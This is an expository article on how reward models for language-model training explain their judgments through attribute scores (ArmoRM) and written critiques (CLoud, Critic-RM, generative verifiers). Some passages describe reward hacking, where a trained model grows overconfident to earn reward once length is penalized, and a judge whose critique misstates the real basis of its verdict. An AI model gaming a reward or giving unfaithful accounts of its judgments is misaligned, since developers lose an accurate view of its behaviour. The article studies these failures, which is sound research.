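# Attribute scores and written critiques as explanations of reward model judgments

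## Reward judgments and two ways to explain them

A reward model judges how good a response is. Developers use its judgments to train a language model, or to pick the best of several answers from one. The final output, called the verdict, is either a number for one response or a choice between two. Many reward models output only the number, so a person who sees it can't tell why the model gave it.

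Researchers have tried to supply the missing reasons for a reward model's judgments in two formats. With a score vector, the model scores every response on the same list of named attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. A critique is a free-text assessment of the response that the model writes before giving its verdict. How far either format explains the verdict depends on how the model produces the reward in that format.

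### From comparisons to a number

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model until it can follow requests. Next, they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

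Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early large test of the method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model on them. Labelers preferred the summaries produced with this method to those the original posters had written. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a general assistant, with a team of 40 contractors as the main source of preferences. Labelers preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had captured the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than "human values" in general.

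The discussion below uses one example. A user asks for a summary of a report in under 100 words. Response A has 160 words, covers every finding and misstates one figure. Response B has 80 words, gets its figures right and omits one finding. Most people would pick B because A breaks the one explicit instruction and gets a fact wrong.

To learn from choices like this, developers usually take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number, where the model would otherwise predict the next word. The result is a scalar reward model. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the numbers it gives to the two responses. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns them into a probability:

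$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the model gives A a reward of 0.4 and B a reward of 1.5. The difference $r_A - r_B$ is −1.1, and $\sigma(-1.1)$ is about 0.25. So the model predicts that a person will pick A over B about one time in four.

Training compares that prediction with what people chose. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.29 if the labeler picked B and about 1.39 if the labeler picked A. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over all the comparisons, which don't include the labelers' reasons for their choices.

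Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula. Rewards of 10.4 and 11.5 would give exactly the same prediction, which means that "1.5" has no meaning on its own. (Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the scale so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.)

### From the number to a trained language model

In the last step of RLHF, the reward replaces the human judge. The simplest way to use it is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to train the language model itself. It usually includes a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting version, because the reward model was trained on little text like that which a much-changed model would write.

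Both the size and the direction of the gap between two rewards matter here. Training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of writing B rather than A by $e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. With the rewards above and $\beta = 1$, those odds roughly triple. With $\beta = 0.5$, they increase by a factor of about nine. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different language models, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

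The reward only approximates what people want, so optimizing too heavily against it can make outputs worse. Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries against an early version of their reward model to different degrees and asked labelers to judge them. Light optimization improved the summaries. Beyond a certain point, they got worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward was anti-correlated with human preference.

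RLHF is no longer the only method for this kind of training. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can reward correctness directly, without a reward model. But nobody has a program that checks whether a summary is good. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward under one training recipe. It found that training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on checkable mathematics did. Gains on open-ended tasks, however, required a reward model, and training with a checker plateaued whatever the prompts were. The results of training on tasks like summarizing therefore still depend a good deal on what the reward model rewards.

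### What a bare number hides

The gap between the rewards of 0.4 and 1.5 could arise because the reward model noticed the wrong figure in A, because it responded to the 100-word limit, or because it gives shorter texts a higher reward whatever the user asked for. Three reward models that each judged in one of these ways would agree on this pair, but they would train three different language models.

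Lamparth and colleagues stress that many reward functions fit the same preference data, and that a larger sample doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. More comparisons rule out some of these functions, but probably not all. Length, confidence and quality tend to occur together in real responses, so a model can predict human choices well while relying on length or confidence instead of quality.

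Length is the best-documented case. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This happened even though the researchers had restricted the training data to posts whose reference summaries fell in a narrow range of lengths, partly to keep length from mattering. The same model did very well on some tests of content. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Its single score therefore mixes real information about the quality of a summary with a spurious effect of length.

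Newer reward models are still biased by length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a widely used benchmark. For each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they collected an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. A model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding, but none of the five did. The oldest favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones penalized length, to the point of preferring short wrong answers to long right ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

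So even someone who knows that reward models have a length bias can't guess its direction from the number. In the example, an older model might favour A for its 160 words, and a newer one might favour B for its 80. The newer model would be right, but it would also have chosen B if the user had asked for 150 words.

Correcting for a known bias without seeing what else the reward depends on can also backfire. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against one of these reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each extra word-piece in the response. The responses got shorter, but they also became overconfident, and the language model's accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. The penalty caused these changes, since confidence and accuracy had stayed the same in training without it. This fits a bias that Fein and colleagues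 had measured. All five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. With length penalized, the language model could still earn reward by sounding confident.

### The same judgment in three forms

The table shows the same judgment of the two summaries as a single number, a score vector and a critique. The scores are illustrative, and each attribute is scored from 0 to 4.

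| Form | Response A (160 words, one wrong figure) | Response B (80 words, one finding missing) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Score vector | correctness 2, completeness 4, instruction-following 1, verbosity 3 | correctness 4, completeness 3, instruction-following 4, verbosity 1 |
| Critique | Covers every finding, but runs well over the 100-word limit and misstates one figure. | Stays within the limit and gets its figures right. Leaves out one finding. |

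The score vector rates every response on the same four attributes. (A high verbosity score means a wordier response, not necessarily a better one.) People have long rated text this way. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers score summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence as well as overall quality, though only to evaluate the finished models. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model on 19 such attributes, hoping that people could see, for example, that a reward was 40% helpfulness and 60% length. The overall verdict is either a computed total, which a known formula derives from the four scores, or a stated total, which the judge writes beside the scores with no formula linking them.

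A critique has no fixed list of attributes, so it can point out the wrong figure in A, which a correctness score of 2 cannot, but it can also leave anything out. Some critiques come from a generative reward model, a language model trained to write a critique or reasoning and then a verdict. Others come from an LLM judge, a general language model that a developer prompts to evaluate responses. Under one widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the judge must give a short explanation before its verdict and must not let length influence the evaluation, though it may not comply. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes one hybrid, a model that writes a critique and then produces a number from it.

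### Four properties, and how they come apart

*Accuracy* is how often the verdict is right, meaning that it agrees with what people prefer or with some fact that settles which response is better. It does not directly measure the quality of the explanation. A reward benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the better response above the worse. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that each come with one chosen and one rejected response. Many of these pairs differ for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or an incorrect fact, and guessing scores 50%. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly sets one correct response against three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Malik and colleagues also found that the top scorer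 is not always the best model to train with, since results could drop sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different model families.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the verdict. It is easily confused with label validity and rationale consistency. Label validity is the degree to which a score measures the attribute it is named after. A "correctness" score that falls whenever a text gets longer has low label validity. Rationale consistency is the share of human annotators' reasons that a model's critique recovers. If annotators chose B because of the wrong figure in A and the word limit, a critique that mentions only the limit recovers half of their reasons. That critique might still be perfectly faithful if the model did not detect the wrong figure.

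*Auditability* is how much of the judgment an outsider can check from the explanation. Anyone can count the words in B, compare its figures with the report, or redo the sum behind a computed total, but they can check much less from a comment like "well written."

*Ease of correction* is how little work people must do to change a judgment they think is wrong without spoiling the judgments that were fine. Changing one weight in a formula takes far less work than collecting thousands of new comparisons and retraining.

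Now suppose a judge that gives shorter text a higher reward picks B for its length, but writes a critique praising B's professional tone. The verdict is accurate, and a benchmark would count it as a win, but the critique is unfaithful. Correcting the figure in A and raising the limit to 200 words would expose this. A would then be the better response, since it would meet the request and omit nothing, but the judge would still pick B. The original critique would have given an auditor no hint of the problem. It could also have misled someone trying to correct the judge, who might gather new comparisons about tone and leave the bias toward short text in place.

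Suppose the judge had instead written that B stays within the limit and gets its figures right. Both claims are true, and an auditor could confirm them in a few minutes. But the verdict didn't depend on either, so this critique is easier to audit than the first but no more faithful.

A score vector can go wrong in a different place, the scores themselves. Suppose the reward is a computed total in which correctness has most of the weight, and B wins on correctness by 4 to 2. The scores determine the total, and anyone can redo the arithmetic. But if the correctness score falls as length increases, the judge is rewarding brevity through a score labeled correctness. A developer who notices the bias can set the weight on verbosity to zero, but length will still affect the total through the correctness score.

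## From attribute scores to a reward

Wang, Xiong and colleagues released ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which has 19 attributes, in 2024. Its calculation is simple enough to follow by hand. The model scores a response on each attribute, subtracts an amount for verbosity, weights the results according to the prompt and adds them up. The subtraction is meant to keep length from affecting the total through the other scores.

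### Nineteen scores from a frozen model

ArmoRM starts from Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in a version that a team including most of the same researchers had already trained as a scalar reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues took off the output layer and froze the rest, so none of its parameters changed afterwards. When this model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it ends with a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, $f(x,y)$. A new linear layer computes each attribute score as a weighted sum of those numbers:

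$$r_i = w_i^\top f(x,y), \qquad i = 1,\dots,19$$

The researchers found the weights $w_i$ by regression, minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. They used about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets and converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Most examples had ratings for only a few of the 19 attributes, so the regression ignored the missing ratings.

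Ratings carry more information than choices. Developers often turn ratings into choices for training, which erases the difference between a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 and a pair rated 2 and 3. Ratings also use the same scale for every prompt, so a predicted 4 is higher than a predicted 2 even when the responses answer different prompts. Rewards from Bradley–Terry training are not comparable across prompts, as Wang, Dong and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* (2024), because the training depends only on the gaps between rewards for the same prompt.

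Five of ArmoRM's attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) come from the HelpSteer dataset. Another five (instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and an overall score) come from UltraFeedback. Five more concern computer code, and one is a true-or-false label for safety. The other three are single ratings, each from a different dataset, and one of these ratings is named "overall quality."

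Helpfulness is on the list twice because 200 people in the United States rated it for HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated it for UltraFeedback, under different instructions, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the two separate. An ArmoRM score therefore predicts the rating that particular raters would give under particular instructions. A few of the 19, such as "overall score," are hardly attributes. If most of a reward comes from "overall score," the scores explain one overall judgment by another.

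### Subtracting verbosity

Most of the scores turned out to rise with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues took this as a bias and subtracted a multiple of the HelpSteer verbosity score from each one:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They set each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity over the responses in UltraFeedback, which means that sorting those responses by the corrected score no longer tends to put the wordy ones at the top or the bottom.

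That is a property of the dataset as a whole. Each $\lambda_i$ is the same for every prompt, so wordy answers may still have an advantage on some kinds of prompt and a disadvantage on others. The correction also can't separate bias from merit, so it removes any credit that longer answers in UltraFeedback earned by including more of what the user needed.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

To rank responses, the model has to reduce 19 corrected scores to one number. Fixed weights seemed too rigid to Wang, Xiong and colleagues. They wanted safety to count heavily on prompts that might draw out a dangerous answer, and very little on requests for help with mathematics. So they added a gating layer, a small neural network that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs one weight $g_i(x)$ per attribute. The weights are never negative and always sum to one. The reward is the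 weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

The gating layer was trained on roughly a million comparisons between responses, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as a scalar reward model, while everything else stayed frozen. Because the scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, the gaps between totals are small, so the loss multiplies them by a scaling factor that starts at 100. With a factor of 100, a gap of 0.02 gives a predicted probability of about 88% that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

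The attribute weights are the ones that best predicted the choices in the data. Nobody rated how much each attribute should count on a given prompt, so the weights don't necessarily match anyone's view of what matters.

The gating layer sees only the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. This makes the margin between them easy to split up, with one part for each attribute:

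$$R_B - R_A = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\bigl(r'_{i,B} - r'_{i,A}\bigr)$$

### The two summaries

In this example, a hypothetical small version of ArmoRM scores the same two summaries and gives weight only to helpfulness and correctness. The scores below are invented, differ from those in the earlier table, and use a 0-to-4 scale for readability. This model scores A, the 160-word summary with a wrong figure, too high.

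| | Weight | $\lambda$ | A, raw | B, raw | A, corrected | B, corrected | Part of B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Correctness | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| Verbosity | none | none | 4.0 | 1.0 | | | |
| Total | | | 3.80 | 3.50 | 2.76 | 3.24 | 0.48 |

Without the correction, A's total is $0.8 \times 4.0 + 0.2 \times 3.0 = 3.8$ and B's is 3.5, so A wins. The correction takes $0.3 \times 4.0 = 1.2$ off A's helpfulness and 0.3 off B's, and it takes 0.4 off A's correctness and 0.1 off B's. B then wins by 3.24 to 2.76. Helpfulness accounts for $0.8 \times (3.2 - 2.8) = 0.32$ of the 0.48 margin, or two thirds.

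The model's raw helpfulness score was half a point higher for A, but a developer who read that breakdown would conclude that the model chose B mainly because it rated B as more helpful. The term labelled "helpfulness" in the breakdown is the raw helpfulness score minus 0.3 times verbosity, and B leads on it only because B is shorter.

Multiplying out the formula gives a better account. The two corrections together subtract $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.26$ for each point of verbosity, so the same total is

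$$R = 0.8\, r_{\text{helpfulness}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{correctness}} - 0.26\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

In these terms, verbosity moves the margin 0.78 towards B, correctness moves it 0.10 towards B, and helpfulness moves it 0.40 towards A. The total is still 0.48 towards B. Both breakdowns add up exactly, but they lead to opposite conclusions about helpfulness. The second is the better one to show people, because each of its terms still predicts the ratings it is named after.

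### Why a weight is not an influence

An attribute's influence on a verdict is its weight times the gap between the two responses' scores on it, so people who look only at the weights will misjudge that influence. In the first breakdown, helpfulness had four times the weight of correctness but only twice the effect, because the two summaries differed half as much on helpfulness as on correctness.

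Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied this for totals that give every criterion the same weight. Suppose a judge's scores on one criterion average 10 points higher for responses that satisfy it than for those that don't, and the difference on another criterion is 2 points. The first criterion then counts five times as much as the second, although their weights are equal. With a small language model as the judge, Fan and colleagues found that the difference between responses that satisfy a criterion and those that don't averaged about 22 points and varied a lot between criteria.

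When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same difference, the share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. This was partly because stretching a weakly separated score also stretches its noise. They got better rankings by capping how much any one criterion could add to the gap between two responses.

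*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about reward models that route each prompt to specialised parts of the network, called experts. Routing weights show which prompts an expert receives, but not which responses it favours. The paper describes each expert by the pairs of responses whose rewards that expert pushes furthest apart.

ArmoRM's sum explains only the model's output layer. For any one prompt, the weights are fixed and every step after the hidden state is linear, so ArmoRM is equivalent to a scalar reward model whose output layer is a sum of named parts. The network below that layer remains opaque. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split rewards from two models, including ArmoRM, into contributions from 64 network components, which also add up exactly. Nadaf then swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected response to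 see how much the reward changed. In ArmoRM, the size of a component's contribution was almost uncorrelated with the size of its effect, though the figures are rough because the test used just one pair of responses for each of three qualities. The attribute scores don't have this problem, since changing one score while holding the others fixed changes the total by exactly the amount the formula gives. This exactness doesn't show how distinct the 19 scores are from one another.

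### ArmoRM's benchmark result, and what came after

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024, compared with 83.6 for the scalar reward model that supplied its frozen parameters. The gain came mostly from reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and the hard chat questions (76.8 against 65.1). ArmoRM did slightly worse on ordinary chat. Its overall score was within half a point of that of a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and it ranked first in the table of open models that Lambert and colleagues published.

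The improvement shouldn't all be credited to the score vector. The two models share their frozen parameters, so the improvement must come from the new layers or from the data that trained them, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Some of that data came from GPT-4's ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that GPT-4 also decided which response was correct for some of RewardBench's hard chat questions, which favours models trained on its preferences.

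By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* called the benchmark no longer relevant for them. It suggested using *RM-Bench* (2024) instead, a harder test on which guessing also scores 50%. Models with attribute scores were at or near the top of RM-Bench's original table in late 2024, with about 70%, but they have since fallen far behind. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists ArmoRM at 69.2%, compared with 92.8% and 96.0% for two models of the same size that output only a number.

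This isn't much evidence against score vectors either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes the improvement to carefully selected preference data. Its stronger model learned from a set of 40 million pairs, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and nobody seems to have trained an ArmoRM-style model on the same data.

### Computed totals and stated totals

ArmoRM's reward is a computed total, because a known formula links it to the scores. The formula can be simpler than ArmoRM's. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a reward model with 70 billion parameters to predict five attributes, then combined them with fixed weights that they found by search:

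$$0.65\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\,\text{correctness} + 0.45\,\text{coherence} + 0.55\,\text{complexity} - 0.4\,\text{verbosity}$$

They used this total to evaluate the model on RewardBench. To train language models, they kept only the first three terms, with the same weights, because those best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. On the raw scores in the table above, assuming the two summaries tie on coherence and complexity, B wins by 1.275 with all five terms but by only 0.075 with three. The same scores can therefore give a clear win or a near tie, so someone checking a computed total needs to know which formula produced the reward in training.

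An overall score that isn't calculated from the attribute scores can disagree with them. This happened in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-4 score responses on four aspects and used a separate prompt to get a critique and an overall score. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, later sorted the responses by overall score and found some with the top score of 10 but a highly negative critique. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, reported a bug, and used the aspect scores instead to train its own model.

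An average of the four aspect scores could not have failed in that way, because it can only be high if the aspect scores are high, but it can still be wrong if those scores are wrong.

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averages and another on the overall scores, with the same additional data in both cases. Across four sets of human preferences, the model trained on averages reached 71.0% accuracy and the other 69.9%, with most of the difference coming from a single set. GPT-4 was shown four responses side by side when it scored the aspects but only one at a time when it gave the overall scores, and that alone might account for the gap. Both reward models output a single number. A model trained on ratings of several attributes outputs a score vector only if the developer trains it to predict each attribute separately.

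### Learned scores and prompted scores

ArmoRM learned its scores from ratings. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback scores from a prompt that described what each score from 1 to 5 meant and required a rationale. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) similarly gives a language model the definition of an attribute and asks for a score at the time of judgment.

A prompted score is based on a written definition, which a developer can change by editing a sentence. A learned score is based on ratings from people or models, so changing what it measures requires new ratings and more training. For a design like ArmoRM, that training takes little compute, and fitting the linear layer needed no GPU. Neither method guarantees that the score measures what its name suggests, because a prompted model may not follow the definition and a learned score will also reflect whatever else influenced the raters.

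In practice the two methods mix. Five of ArmoRM's scores are trained to predict what GPT-4 wrote when prompted for UltraFeedback. An error in how GPT-4 assesses honesty would carry over to ArmoRM's honesty score, and then to any language model trained with ArmoRM.

### Who gave the ratings, and who chose the attributes

HelpSteer2 is the best-documented set of human ratings of this kind. Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA collected two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators, from a pool of about 1,000 in the United States, rated each response from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes as in the original *HelpSteer* (2023).

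The instructions to annotators show how much one label can cover. They describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating," which makes it closer to a verdict than to one attribute among five. Correctness includes completeness, so A's wrong figure and B's missing finding would both lower the same score. Annotators had separate boxes to tick for incorrect and missing information, but the reward model learned to predict only the five scores. Annotators rate verbosity relative to what the prompt asks for, not by word count. In one worked example, a bare "No" to a yes-or-no question gets full marks for helpfulness, while a correct full sentence loses a point. The helpfulness ratings therefore already include some of the penalty for wordiness. Perhaps unsurprisingly, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in this data.

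Agreement between annotators was poor at first. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, it was 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. Clearer instructions, the removal of unreliable annotators and filtering that discarded about half of all annotations raised these to 0.79 and 0.43. The last filter removed responses on which annotators differed widely about helpfulness, so part of the final figure for that attribute is a product of the filtering. *Poolwise* (2026) compared single annotators in HelpSteer2 with the others who rated the same response, and estimated their reliability at 0.62 for helpfulness, 0.63 for correctness, 0.44 for verbosity, 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. A model trained on these ratings therefore gets a much less reliable signal for coherence than for helpfulness, though its scores for both look equally precise.

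UltraFeedback is far larger, with about 256,000 responses, because GPT-4 did the rating. Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgment on 400 pairs of responses and found that it agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other. The check covered only which response was better overall, so it doesn't show that the four aspect scores match what people would give.

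The researchers chose the attributes in both datasets, and the reward can reflect only those attributes. NVIDIA's annotators marked each response pass or fail for safety, but safety isn't one of the five attributes the reward model predicts. Cui and colleagues deliberately left out safety-oriented conversations, so ArmoRM's safety score had to come from a third dataset.

*Helpful or Safe?* compared ArmoRM's scores with the labels on 500 random pairs from a widely used version of UltraFeedback that keeps only which response was better. ArmoRM's total score agreed with the labels on 74.6% of the pairs. Its safety score alone agreed on 45.2%, slightly but significantly less than chance. Agreement near 50% is expected where safety isn't at stake, as in most ordinary conversations. The slightly lower figure suggests that, where helpfulness and safety conflicted, the labels tended to favor the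 more helpful response. The labels don't show this trade-off, which someone made when reducing several scores to one label.

Newer systems often let a language model choose the criteria for each prompt instead of using the fixed list. In *MatrixReward* (2026), the model receives a prompt and four answers already ranked by overall score, then writes three to five criteria for that prompt and weights each from 1 to 3. For the summaries, one criterion could be "stays under 100 words," which is much easier to check than a correctness score of 3.0. But scores can then no longer be compared across prompts. And because the model receives the ranking before it writes the criteria, they may fit the ranking without being the reasons for it.

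## From a written critique to a reward

Training requires a numerical reward. A formula can compute one from a score vector, but a critique is prose, so designers get the number in one of three ways. They can add an output layer that computes a reward from the critique. They can have the model end its critique with a word such as "Yes" and use the probability of that word as the reward. Or they can have the model write out scores or a choice, and use reinforcement learning to reward it when the outcome matches a label.

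### An output layer that reads the critique

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had other language models write critiques and gave them to a reward model as extra input. That reward model needs a second model for every judgment. CLoud (short for Critique-out-Loud), the hybrid that Ankner and colleagues built, writes its own critiques. It keeps the layer that a language model uses to predict words and adds a reward head, a layer that outputs a number. Given a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, CLoud first writes a critique $c$. The reward head then uses all three to compute the reward $r(x, y, c)$.

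Training takes three steps. First, the model learns to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model that gave step-by-step feedback on what each response got right and wrong. Next, the model writes its own critiques of the same responses, and these replace the borrowed ones. Finally, the whole model trains on the new critiques with a joint loss. For a pair in which $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other, the loss is

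$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+,c^+) - r(x,y^-,c^-)\bigr) \;-\; \lambda\bigl[\log p(c^+ \mid x,y^+) + \log p(c^- \mid x,y^-)\bigr]$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss of a scalar reward model, except that the rewards also depend on the critiques. The second is the usual loss for predicting text, which keeps the model able to write critiques while it learns to score. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term measures whether a critique is true or whether the reward follows from it.

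Ankner and colleagues trained CLoud using critiques written by Llama-3.1-405B, as an approximation of the human critiques they would ideally have used. The same model also decided which response in each pair was better, so neither the preferences nor the reasons in the training data came from people.

CLoud beat ordinary scalar reward models on RewardBench by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 with 70 billion. The benefit was smaller when Ankner and colleagues used the models to pick the best of 16 responses. CLoud then raised the win rate by 1.84 points with 8 billion parameters and by 0.89 with 70 billion. The scalar models learned only which response was better, whereas CLoud also learned from long written feedback by a far larger model. Some of the gain may therefore come from that feedback rather than from reasoning in writing.

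Replacing the borrowed critiques with self-written ones was essential. Ankner and colleagues trained another version on the borrowed critiques throughout. When used, this version still based its scores on its own critiques, which differed from the ones its reward head was trained on. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 5.60 points lower than CLoud's at the smaller size and 3.03 points lower at the larger. The loss at the smaller size is greater than CLoud's gain over a scalar model. This suggests that the reward head uses the critique, since a head that ignored it should have lost little accuracy from the mismatch.

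CLoud can also write several critiques of one response and average the rewards:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y,c_i)$$

Averaging the rewards from up to 16 critiques improved accuracy only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points at the smaller size and 0.49 at the larger. Averaging also makes the reward harder to explain. Suppose CLoud writes three critiques of summary A, the one with 160 words and a wrong figure. One critique points out both faults and leads to a reward of 0.1, another mentions only the length and leads to 0.2, and the last praises the coverage and leads to 0.9. The average is 0.4, which matches none of the three rewards, so reading just one critique will give a misleading account of the score.

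### Filtering a model's own critiques

CLoud's method needs a stronger model to write the first critiques, and developers of the strongest model don't have one. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. Their system, Critic-RM, starts from Llama-3.1-70B, which writes ten critiques of each response and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each one. Yu and colleagues keep a pair of responses only if the preferred response has the higher average score. B is the preferred summary, so they would keep the pair if A's ten scores averaged 6.1 and B's averaged 7.4. If the averages were reversed, they would discard the pair and all twenty critiques.

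The model then improves the remaining critiques, either by merging them into summaries or by rating them and keeping the best two for each response. The scores from 1 to 10 are not used again. As in CLoud, a reward head computes the final reward from the response and the critique.

Critique writing benefits from repeated training on varied examples, but a reward head tends to overfit when trained on the same comparisons more than once. So Critic-RM trains only on critique writing during its first pass through the data. During the second pass, the weight on critique writing falls steadily from 100% to 10%, while the weight on predicting preferences rises from 0% to 90%.

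Yu and colleagues trained every model on the same preference data. On RewardBench, their scalar reward model scored 86.4%, their version of CLoud 87.6%, and Critic-RM 89.6% or 90.5%, depending on how it refined the critiques. CLoud's lead over the scalar model was 1.2 points, far less than in the original CLoud experiments. How much critiques help seems to depend heavily on the starting model and the data.

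Critic-RM did worse without the filter, especially on hard chat questions. Some of the filter's benefit may come from removing pairs with wrong labels rather than from better critiques. The filter only checks that the scores agree with the label, so a critique that criticizes A's tone but doesn't mention the wrong figure can pass if B's average score is higher.

### A verdict in one word

A generative reward model doesn't need a reward head, because a language model already assigns a probability to every word it might write next. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to judge solutions to mathematics problems by answering "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The reward is the probability of "Yes":

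$$r(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c)$$

In the simpler version, the model answers immediately, without a critique $c$. In the other, the model first writes a critique that checks the solution step by step, and Zhang and colleagues usually averaged the probability over 32 such critiques. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) call using a label's probability as the reward a classic method for generative reward models.

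One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how a written critique can catch an error that a numeric score misses. In a math word problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for the bundle. The proposed solution takes $10 as the combined price and gets $8 for the bundle instead of $16. A verifier that outputs only a number gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier identified the faulty step in its critique and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

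Some designs use a difference of log-probabilities instead. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, trained models to answer whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as accuracy of information. The reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 for summary A and 0.82 for summary B, and "No" the rest, the rewards are about 0.4 and 1.5, which match the scalar model's rewards in the original example. Unlike a probability, this reward has no upper limit, so it can still separate two responses that both almost certainly satisfy the principle.

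Wang, Zeng and colleagues used this formula for two reward models, one that answers in under a tenth of a second and one that writes out its reasoning first and takes more than ten seconds. The formula works just as well without a critique. A critique can change the probabilities because the model reads it before answering, but the model also reads the prompt and the response.

Good critiques to train on are hard to get. A natural method is to have a model write many critiques and keep those that reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the critiques they kept were often still poor, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. They got better critiques by giving the writing model a correct solution to compare against, and they left that solution out when training the verifier. For most summaries, nobody can supply such a solution.

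### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In 2025, researchers began to train judges with reinforcement learning, the method that had worked for mathematics. The judge writes its own criteria, applies them and gives a verdict. It receives a reward if the verdict matches the label.

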